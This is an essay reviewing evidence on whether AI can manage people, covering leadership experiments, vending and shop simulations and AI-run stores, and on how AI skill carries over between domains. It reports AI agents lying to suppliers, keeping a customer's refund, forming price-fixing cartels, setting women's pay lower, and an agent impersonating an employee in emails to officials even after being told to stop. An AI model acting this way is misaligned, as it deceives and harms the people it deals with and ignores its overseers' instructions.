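A team may succeed because it has a good leader or just because it has good members. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) separated the two effects by randomly assigning each of 249 people to lead six groups of three followers. They looked for leaders whose groups consistently did better than the members' own abilities predicted. One group could do so by luck, but if all six did, the leader probably contributed.

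The groups solved puzzles, such as working out why a machine had broken down. Each member received eight clues, half of which nobody else could see, and followers could exchange messages only with the leader. The leader had to get the right clues from the followers before time ran out, then say how likely each of five possible answers was.

A group's score can be written as G = S + α + e. S is the score predicted from the leader's technical skills, such as typing speed and puzzle-solving, α is what the leader adds beyond those skills, and e is everything else, including luck. Averaging a leader's six groups leaves α unchanged but divides the typical size of e by about 2.4, the square root of six. Replacing an average leader with one who was one standard deviation better raised a group's score by about 0.65 standard deviations, or 0.55 after allowing for technical skills. Leaders one standard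 deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, while those one standard deviation below average solved 10%.

Each leader also led six teams in which GPT-4o played the followers. People who led humans well tended to lead AI agents well too, with a correlation of 0.67. Six puzzles measure skill imperfectly, and random error pulls a correlation towards zero. To correct for this, Weidmann and colleagues divided the figure by an estimate of how reliable the two tests were (about 0.83) and got 0.81. Good leaders asked more questions and took more turns in conversation, but didn't write more words.

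In this experiment, human leaders who expressed more positive emotion had more successful human teams, but their AI teams did no better. Warmth may not have caused the human teams' success, since cheerful leaders could differ in other ways. But if it did, an AI trained to lead only AI teams might not learn that warmth matters. The experiment tested only human leaders, so it doesn't show whether an AI can lead.

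### Chief executives in a game, shopkeepers in a simulation

AI makes its best decisions in simulations. In 2024 Hamza Mudassir and colleagues described in *Harvard Business Review* a game in which 344 people, including students and bank executives, ran a simulated car company. GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, including profit. But the game's board of directors dismissed it sooner than the best students, because it coped badly with sudden shocks such as a collapse in demand.

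Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, has a longer simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page explains that a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that GPT-5.2 finished with $3,591, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,017. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, roughly eight times the best of these scores.

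A newer model did better in a harder version, where several models run competing vending machines and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier results, because competition changes what a machine can earn. The article also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it.

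Some of the money came from behaviour that would get a real manager into trouble. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer, and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the lab's other business simulations. Price-fixing is a crime in many countries, but the vending score doesn't include fines or lost customers, so a model can raise its score by behaving in ways that make it a worse leader.

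### Shops with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested a version of Claude, called Claudius, by having it run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because staff persuaded Claudius to sell tungsten cubes for less than they cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better software, in which weeks with a loss became rare and the shop expanded to New York and London.

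The company also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop more per sale than discounts did. Cash refused over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Some nights, the two programs exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. They ran on the same underlying model, so Cash had many of the weaknesses it was supposed to correct.

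Anthropic found that procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped much more than an AI boss did. But people could still fool Claudius. It was willing to agree to buy onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 American law forbids, and it offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. After a dubious vote on what to call the AI boss, Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them act more like friends than like shopkeepers.

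The customers there were colleagues, many of whom enjoyed causing trouble, whereas Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026, sells to the public. Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired staff. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted that the store would be profitable within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

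Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon in September. It had $60,000 left, and sales were far below the cost of running Luna, the AI that manages it. Luna kept asking staff to pick up a loose coaster that was really an electrical cover fixed to the floor. One clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store", but he also called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

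That flexibility had a drawback. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after people at Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and they then carried out the dismissal. A co-founder said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The magazine SUCCESS reports that, more seriously, Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it hired.

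Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the lab's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until staff pointed out that they would probably explode. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to alcohol licensing officials under an employee's name, and again under another name after being told to stop. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, the café spent most of its budget of over $21,000 in its first weeks, largely on one-time costs. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that the AI often cost as much to run as the café took in.

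These shops are poor evidence of how much worse AI is than people at management, because nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager. New shops often lose money, and an experienced retailer might also have failed to sell board games and candles on that street. Luna also runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which isn't one of the strongest current models. But some of the mistakes are clear without a direct comparison. Few café managers would order eggs they couldn't cook, and even fewer would forget a rule they had written about a worker who was late three times out of four.

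### Drafting what a group can accept

Coordinating a group often means finding out what everyone thinks and proposing something they can all live with. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain, in small groups that discussed divisive political questions. It worked in four steps:

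1. Each member wrote down an opinion.
2. A language model drafted several statements meant to represent the whole group.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated vote picked the winner.
4. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

Members preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a narrow lead over mediators who were other participants rather than professionals. The AI also had the advantage of comparing many drafts against a separate prediction for each member, which a person would struggle to do. The task suits AI well because people's rankings provide quick feedback for training.

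Newer systems, such as the AI go-between that improved deals two people had already reached, help people coordinate in other ways. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested AI as a colleague by randomly assigning 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank with either another person or an AI agent. Teams with an AI made 50% more advertisements per worker and wrote better text, though teams of two people produced better images. This is evidence that AI can share work with people, but the study did not test whether it can organise them, because the AI was not in charge of anyone.

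People can ignore a bad suggestion from a mediator or colleague, so in that respect those roles are easier than a leader's. A leader also has to settle disagreements that no wording can resolve, such as which of two departments will lose staff. Participants in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), a study of what workers and managers expect from AI copies of managers, made a similar distinction. They were happy to hand over approvals of expenses, leave and timesheets, freeing managers for strategy and relationships. One worker thought such agents still missed people's unspoken intentions when scheduling or making trade-offs.

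### Reminders, feedback and encouragement

The best-known trial of an AI manager took place at a Canadian marketing agency that employs students remotely. The software company Inspira ran it with academics from three American universities. The BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?* says 26 employees had a human manager, an AI manager or both. The managers tried to get them to plan their workdays in advance and log in on time.

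| Manager | Success at getting staff to plan their day | Success at getting staff to log in on time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 44% | 42% |
| Human | 45% | 44% |
| Both | 72% | 46% |

The AI did almost as well as the human manager, and the two together were much better at getting people to plan. But each group had only about nine members, so one or two unusually organised students could explain a large difference. Inspira also sells the software.

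*Is There Management Potential for AI?* (Grensing-Pophal) describes what seems to be the same trial but gives different results. It reports 27 employees and success rates for planning of 74.32% for the AI and 60.41% for the human manager. The two accounts may cover different periods or count success differently, but they conflict on whether the AI did better than the human. The trial therefore shows at most that an AI can remind people about as well as a person can. That is not enough to count as leadership, since calendar alerts do something similar.

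Giving feedback on someone's work is closer to what leaders do. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (2021) found that feedback from AI created value for a company, but that telling employees it came from AI offset the benefit. Disclosure did less harm among employees who had worked there longer. The paper suggests giving AI feedback to experienced staff and human feedback to newcomers, who may need more reassurance that someone supports them.

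The human baseline for motivating people is not very high. HRreview cites Gallup surveys in which the average manager had 12.1 direct reports and only 16% of employees described their last conversation with their manager as extremely meaningful. An AI with time for everyone could improve on that without coming close to a great manager. But great managers also persuade people to do things they would rather not do, and AI debt collectors have had trouble getting borrowers to keep their promises to pay.

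### Whether people accept an AI in charge

Cui and Yasseri (2025), in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, put 556 Americans into teams of three to identify a robber among cartoon suspects. They told each team that a human or AI manager would award the best player an extra 50p. A program actually picked the winner at random, with no real manager involved, so any difference in ratings of the managers came from their label and the result.

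Before the task, people generally rated human managers above AI ones. Afterwards, their ratings depended more on whether they had won the prize. Winners rated their manager as more trustworthy, competent and fair than before, whether it was human or AI, while losers rated theirs lower. Ratings fell most among losers whose AI manager had a woman's name or picture. Women who lost despite thinking they had contributed most lowered their ratings of human managers more than of AI ones, perhaps because they had expected better of a person.

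This suggests that people may accept an AI's authority as long as it gives them what they want. But losing 50p in a twelve-minute game matters far less than losing a job. Li and Bitterly (2025) found that workers trust AI managers less than human ones. In further studies with more than 1,500 American employees, reported in the HKUST Business Review, people strongly preferred a human in situations that called for empathy, such as a personal crisis, even when the AI's words and actions were identical.

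Surveys of employees show mixed support for AI managers. In one by Businessolver, which sells employee benefits software, 42% of workers in 2025 said they would be comfortable reporting to an AI manager, up from 26% a year earlier. But Workplace Insight's *Third of people think AI would do a better job* reports that 74.2% of 600 British employees wanted feedback from their line manager and only 14.2% from an AI. Enthusiasm also rose with rank. Among directors, 64% thought an AI manager would make them more productive, compared with only 26.2% of entry-level staff, whom an AI would be most likely to manage.

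People's acceptance of AI also depends on how much power it has. Lau's *Human Resources, Non-Human Decisions* describes research in which support for AI at work fell sharply once it could decide without human oversight. *Study Adds Nuance to AI Investment Debate* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports a hiring experiment that fits this pattern. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 67,000 job seekers to an interview with an AI, an interview with a human recruiter or a choice between them. Of those given a choice, 78% picked the AI, and applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers. But human recruiters still decided whom to hire, so the applicants who chose the AI were accepting it only as an interviewer.

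Employees of the AI-run shops don't fully depend on a machine either, because Andon Labs formally employs Luna's staff and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). This protects the workers and keeps a company accountable for Luna's decisions, but it also means we can't tell from these shops whether people would work for an AI that controlled their livelihood.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, AI companies argued publicly about how much power people should hand over to AI. On 25 November the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will let superintelligent AI make decisions on its behalf, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

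Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek. He said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and that governing a society was different from completing a task such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

If a machine made fewer fatal mistakes than doctors or drivers, insisting on a human decision would lead to more deaths, and Waymo's safety record suggests that this is a real possibility. But people might not be able to remove a bad superintelligent leader, as voters and shareholders can with a human one. Good results at a task also don't show that a machine would choose good goals.

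Amodei's distinction between driving and governing is useful for the clearest cases, but most management falls between the two. Andon Labs gave Luna a goal, to make a profit, much as a passenger gives a car a destination. But in pursuing that goal, Luna decided how much women would earn. So a company that gives an AI only a task may still be letting it make rules for people who never agreed to them.

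### Why leadership is hard to test

A company's results take years to appear and depend partly on luck, which people can easily mistake for skill. If 1,000 chief executives had no effect on their companies, and each had an even chance of beating the competition in any year, about 31 of them would still beat it five years in a row.

People's reactions to an AI manager can also make it look better or worse than it is. Luna's clerk sometimes ignores an instruction to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave customers unattended, which may be sensible. But if staff ignored good instructions because they came from a machine, the AI's decisions would look worse than they were. Curious visitors could have the opposite effect by keeping a badly run shop in business. Both reactions may fade. Anthropic's staff eventually grew tired of tricking Claudius, which made it look like a better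 shopkeeper.

Simulated organisations could provide thousands of cases to study. *Organizing Intelligence*, a research primer from Stanford University and Google DeepMind, discusses using them to study how an organisation's behaviour arises from many small interactions. They would be more useful for testing stock control or pricing than for testing whether a leader can inspire people. If simulated workers respond to a leader's warmth as little as GPT-4o did, a cold and efficient leader will seem more effective in the simulation than in an office with human workers.

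### Three years in 270 branches

A chain of shops or cafés could run a much better trial, because it has many similar branches. It would randomly assign 90 branches to experienced human managers, 90 to an AI and 90 to human managers with an AI adviser. Every manager, human or AI, would have the same budget and power over prices, stock and hiring. Each AI-run branch would need a person to open the doors and carry boxes, so the other branches should get an extra assistant too. The company could block illegal or dangerous decisions, but would have to count how often it did so.

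To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in profit of 0.3 standard deviations, the trial would normally need about 175 branches in each group. If a branch's earlier profits explained half of the variation in its later ones, adjusting for them would reduce the number to about 88. Three years should be long enough for novelty to wear off and for something to go badly wrong, such as a supplier's bankruptcy or a bad flu season. Halfway through, some branches would switch between human and AI managers, to separate the manager's effect from the branch's. Weidmann and colleagues did much the same by moving leaders between groups.

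The researchers would subtract the cost of running the AI, and any fines, from its branches' profits. They would also record how many employees left, how many were off sick and how many wanted to keep their manager. If the AI's branches earned as much as the others and kept their staff as long, the AI would have matched ordinary managers. To call it superhuman, researchers would need to compare it with the chain's best managers, chosen on their results before the trial so that luck during the trial didn't affect the choice.

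Even then, head office would have chosen what kind of shops to run. An investment fund that owned several hundred small companies could test that part of leadership by letting an AI choose the strategy for a random half of them. The test would take at least five years, and the fund's investors would have to be willing to wait that long.

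## Whether progress in one domain carries over to others, and how past forecasts fared

People disagree about whether an AI that became much better at proving theorems would also become better at running a café. Those who think general intelligence brings every other skill expect that it eventually would, while those who think feedback and data decide the order in which AI acquires skills expect it to need separate practice with cafés. Researchers can test this by checking whether systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Old forecasts also provide evidence, because the forecasters predicted an order before they knew the result.

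### How to find a general factor

Psychologists have long studied the same question in people. To look for a general factor like Spearman's g, they use factor analysis or a simpler relative, principal component analysis, which works like this:

1. Give many people the same tests and put all the scores on one scale.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. It is 0 if the scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion.
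3. Find the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people.

If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, this sum accounts for (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k of the variation. With ten tests and a correlation of 0.4, the share is (1 + 3.6) ÷ 10, or 46%, which is typical for people.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, stresses that such a factor summarises the correlations without explaining them. They could come from a single mental capacity, from many small abilities that several tests share, or from abilities that help one another develop.

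### The same pattern in AI scores

Developers use standard tests called benchmarks to compare AI models. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, and this correlation is stronger than it is for people's test scores. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that one factor accounted for 66% of the variation between models, compared with 40% to 50% in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found 90%, but for only 19 models on five benchmarks. Using fewer tests raises the percentage, since even four unrelated tests would give 25%.

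Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used newer and more varied benchmarks and found that one component captured about half the variation in scores. In later work, Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation between models' rankings on two benchmarks was 0.79 when both were in the same category and 0.68 when they were in different ones. So a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at coding too.

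Improvement over time could explain this more simply than the view that general intelligence brings the other skills. Newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, and they would do so even if developers had worked on each skill separately. Similarly, among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover models from a wide range of years.

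Epoch AI calls the factor "deep" if a single ability governs many tasks, so that improving it improves them all, and "contingent" if developers improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. The 2025 analysis found slight evidence that the factor is contingent. Anthropic's Claude models were unusually good at working as agents but weaker than expected at vision and advanced mathematics, so Anthropic's work on coding agents apparently hadn't helped much with mathematics. However, this pattern was barely statistically significant, and in 2026 a Claude model found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Either the benefit of the coding work spread to mathematics later, or Anthropic worked on mathematics separately.

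Krakauer also found that the general factor had weakened. It accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after developers began to specialise in reasoning. However, the second figure comes from just four models, and some of the benchmarks had become too easy to distinguish the best models.

A bigger limitation is that the twelve benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch AI's main component test things like science, programming, mathematics, computer games and computer-aided design. None of them tests whether a model can move a robot, comfort somebody or lead a team, so a strong general factor in these scores is almost no evidence about most human skills besides reasoning.

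### Carry-over between robot tasks

Robotics offers more direct tests. In the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), researchers pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, including their own recordings of more than 500 tasks. They then fine-tuned it on one task at a time and compared each fine-tuned model with a specialist, a policy of the same design trained only on that task.

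They ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. In the real trials, evaluators didn't know which policy controlled the robot, the order was random, and each policy started with the objects in the same places.

The pretrained model did better overall. On 16 simulated tasks that were in its pretraining data, it was significantly better than the specialist on three and worse on one. When the researchers changed the lighting, colours and camera positions, it was better on ten and worse on one, so pretraining helped more in unfamiliar conditions. It needed only a third to a fifth of the data to match a specialist. At setting a breakfast table, which was not in its pretraining data, it did better with 15% of the recordings than the specialist did with all of them.

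This is strong evidence that practice at some robot tasks helps with others. It doesn't show that knowledge from outside robotics helps, because both policies used the same image-reading component, already trained on captioned pictures.

### From pictures and words to robot arms

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, tested whether training from outside robotics carries over to robot control. They turned nine vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, into robot policies by adding a small component and training them on robot data. Policies without the earlier training on images and text did very badly in two of the three simulators, so this earlier training clearly helped.

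But models that were better at answering questions about images were also better at controlling a robot in only one of the simulators. In another, the smallest model succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a model 18 times its size. Extra training on questions about distances and positions didn't help either. The main obstacle seemed to be that the models had learned to detect the visual features that matter for describing a scene, which are not always the ones that matter for moving a gripper. Zhang and colleagues didn't test physical robots.

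Learning one skill can also damage another. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Intention to Execution* that training a vision-language model on robot actions can weaken its general reasoning.

General-purpose models are getting better at controlling robots. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested several language models on a range of robot bodies, mostly in simulation. The overall score more than tripled between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview. This is the best evidence that broad progress in AI reaches bodily skill, but the scores started very low. When the models moved a robot arm directly, even the best completed only 5.5% of the tasks.

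Letting models reason for longer rarely helped. Giving Mythos Preview a movable marker that identified the object under it and showed the object's distance raised its success rate on ten tasks from 6% to 32%. The model seems to have lacked spatial information more than reasoning.

General intelligence could bring bodily skill indirectly, with a language model acting as the engineer and training a policy to control the robot. Berman and colleagues tested this by giving models four hours, a graphics chip and control over the reward and training environment. Newer Claude models trained better walking policies than older ones, but no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. On simpler problems, nearly all the models did better by writing a control program than by training a policy. These experiments show that AI can do some of a robot engineer's work, but not that it speeds up the training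 of useful robots.

### From reasoning to writing and persuasion

The evidence on whether better reasoners are also better with people is mostly indirect. Making language models larger increased their persuasiveness less than further training could, and trained readers preferred AI prose only when it came from fine-tuned models. Some of the best models at agent tasks performed near chance at judging research proposals. A model can even be good at one social skill and weak at a closely related one. GPT-4o wrote the best replies in group conversations but often missed its turn to speak.

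General ability still matters, because a model that had never learned English couldn't learn to write like Salman Rushdie from his novels alone. Broad training seems to give models a head start in many domains, including some robot tasks, while specific data and feedback determine how far they get. This is closer to the view that feedback and data determine the order in which AI advances across domains, though a much more capable AI might need less specific training.

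### The bottlenecks of 2013

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of jobs were at risk of automation. They named three bottlenecks to automation that would protect the rest: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Journalists, scientists and software engineers were among the workers they considered safe.

Ten years later, Frey and Osborne revised two of the three in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They now expected AI to take over many online social tasks, as well as creative work that recombines existing ideas. They still thought it would struggle with wholly new ideas, relationships that depend on meeting in person, and manual work in places not set up for robots.

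Frey and Osborne's forecast about manual work has held up well, but they were less accurate about language models. They thought the models competed with "average human talent rather than with superstars" and might already be close to their upper limit. Within three years, AI had out-argued champion debaters and solved problems that the best mathematicians could not. Frey and Osborne expected the models to run short of human writing to learn from. In mathematics, however, models can also learn from answers that a program has checked, so they can go beyond imitating human writing.

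Their reasoning in 2013 was better than their forecast. They noted that a computer could make subtle jokes if it had a large database of human jokes and a way to measure how good its own were. Language models now have both the data and the feedback.

### Dates from AI researchers

Two large surveys asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do particular tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports answers from 352 respondents in 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 in late 2023. The dates in the table are when respondents, on average, gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do each task. The 2016 date for laundry is instead the median of just 14 answers reproduced in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

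| Task | Forecast (year of survey) | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a high-school essay | 2026 (2016) | Done by 2023 |
| Folding laundry | About 2022 (2016); by 2033 (2023) | Works in some homes, but slowly and unreliably |
| Winning a city race on two legs | By 2033 (2023) | Robot beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 |
| Writing a bestseller | 2049 (2016); by 2033 (2023) | Strong short passages and some popular Kindle books |
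| Working as a surgeon | 2053 (2016) | One stage of an operation, on pig organs |
| Wiring a new house | 2040 (2023) | Robots can plug in exposed connectors |
| Proving theorems that top journals would publish | 2045 (2023) | Done in 2026 |
| Solving famous open problems in mathematics | 2050 (2023) | Done in 2026 |

The researchers were too pessimistic about mathematics, by about 19 and 24 years, and too optimistic about laundry. In 2023 they still expected robots to fold laundry more than a decade before AI proved an important theorem, but AI proved one first. They had assumed that what is hard for people must be hard for machines, a mistake Moravec had warned about 35 years earlier.

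The respondents may have made a similar mistake about jobs by overestimating how hard their own work was to automate. When Grace and colleagues asked which occupations would be among the last that machines could take over, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by science. Healthcare, management and the arts came next. The answer about management still looks reasonable.

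No single date deserves much weight, because the forecasts depended heavily on how the questions were worded. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. But for automating every occupation, which should be nearly the same thing, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may have been more likely to think of manual work when asked about occupations. Both questions also excluded any advantage that comes from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, so the answers can't be used to test the view that some excellence depends on being human.

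### Two forecasts for humanoids

Forecasts about humanoid robots are too recent to judge fully. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* quotes two that conflict. In March 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called general-purpose humanoids "a few-years-away problem". That September, Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids, "even with minimal dexterity", was more than ten years away.

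Brooks's forecast is more precise, so events could refute it sooner. Rivière and Denain report that the battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to insert connectors into battery packs and claims they are 99% reliable at human speed. The connectors are on flexible cables, so the job takes some dexterity. If the robots earn CATL more than they cost, Brooks's forecast was wrong within months, but their cost isn't known.

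Huang's "a few years" would ordinarily mean by about 2028. Figure's robots succeeded at only 56% of their household jobs in September 2026, so they would have to improve quickly to meet that date. That is possible, since robots have surprised sceptics before. Benjie Holson, who designed the household challenges, admitted in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he had "wildly underestimated" robots with simple grippers and no sense of touch.

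### Whose order did best

The view that bodily skill comes last was more accurate than the surveyed researchers' forecasts about mathematics and laundry, but it holds only with Goldberg's exception for skills that engineers can simulate, such as running and drone racing. The view that general intelligence brings every other skill also implied that research ability would come before household robots, but most of the other results can't be evidence for or against it until general intelligence arrives.

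The view that feedback and data decide the order in which AI masters skills fits the most cases, because it can explain why robots learned to sprint before they could do the laundry and why AI mastered proofs before running a shop. It has two weaknesses. First, table tennis scores higher than persuasion on the view's four conditions, yet AI has out-argued world champions while the best men would probably still beat Ace at table tennis. Second, the scores came after many of the results. Frey and Osborne used similar reasoning in advance and were wrong about two of their three bottlenecks.

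The choice of tasks can also change which view looks best. Comparing only theorems, essays, laundry and house wiring would make Moravec look right about everything. Replacing laundry and wiring with sprinting and drone racing would make him look wrong, since a drone beat human champions in 2023, three years before AI solved famous problems in mathematics. The view based on feedback does well on both lists, but only if its scores for each task are fair.

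Even a sensible list can miss how automation happens. Frey and Osborne point out that nobody built a robot to carry a ladder and climb lampposts. Electric street lights reduced the lamplighter's job to turning a switch, and substations later took over the switching. House wiring could be automated similarly if factories built walls with the cables already inside. The forecast that robots will be able to wire a new house by 2040 might then fail, even if machines had taken over most of that work from electricians.
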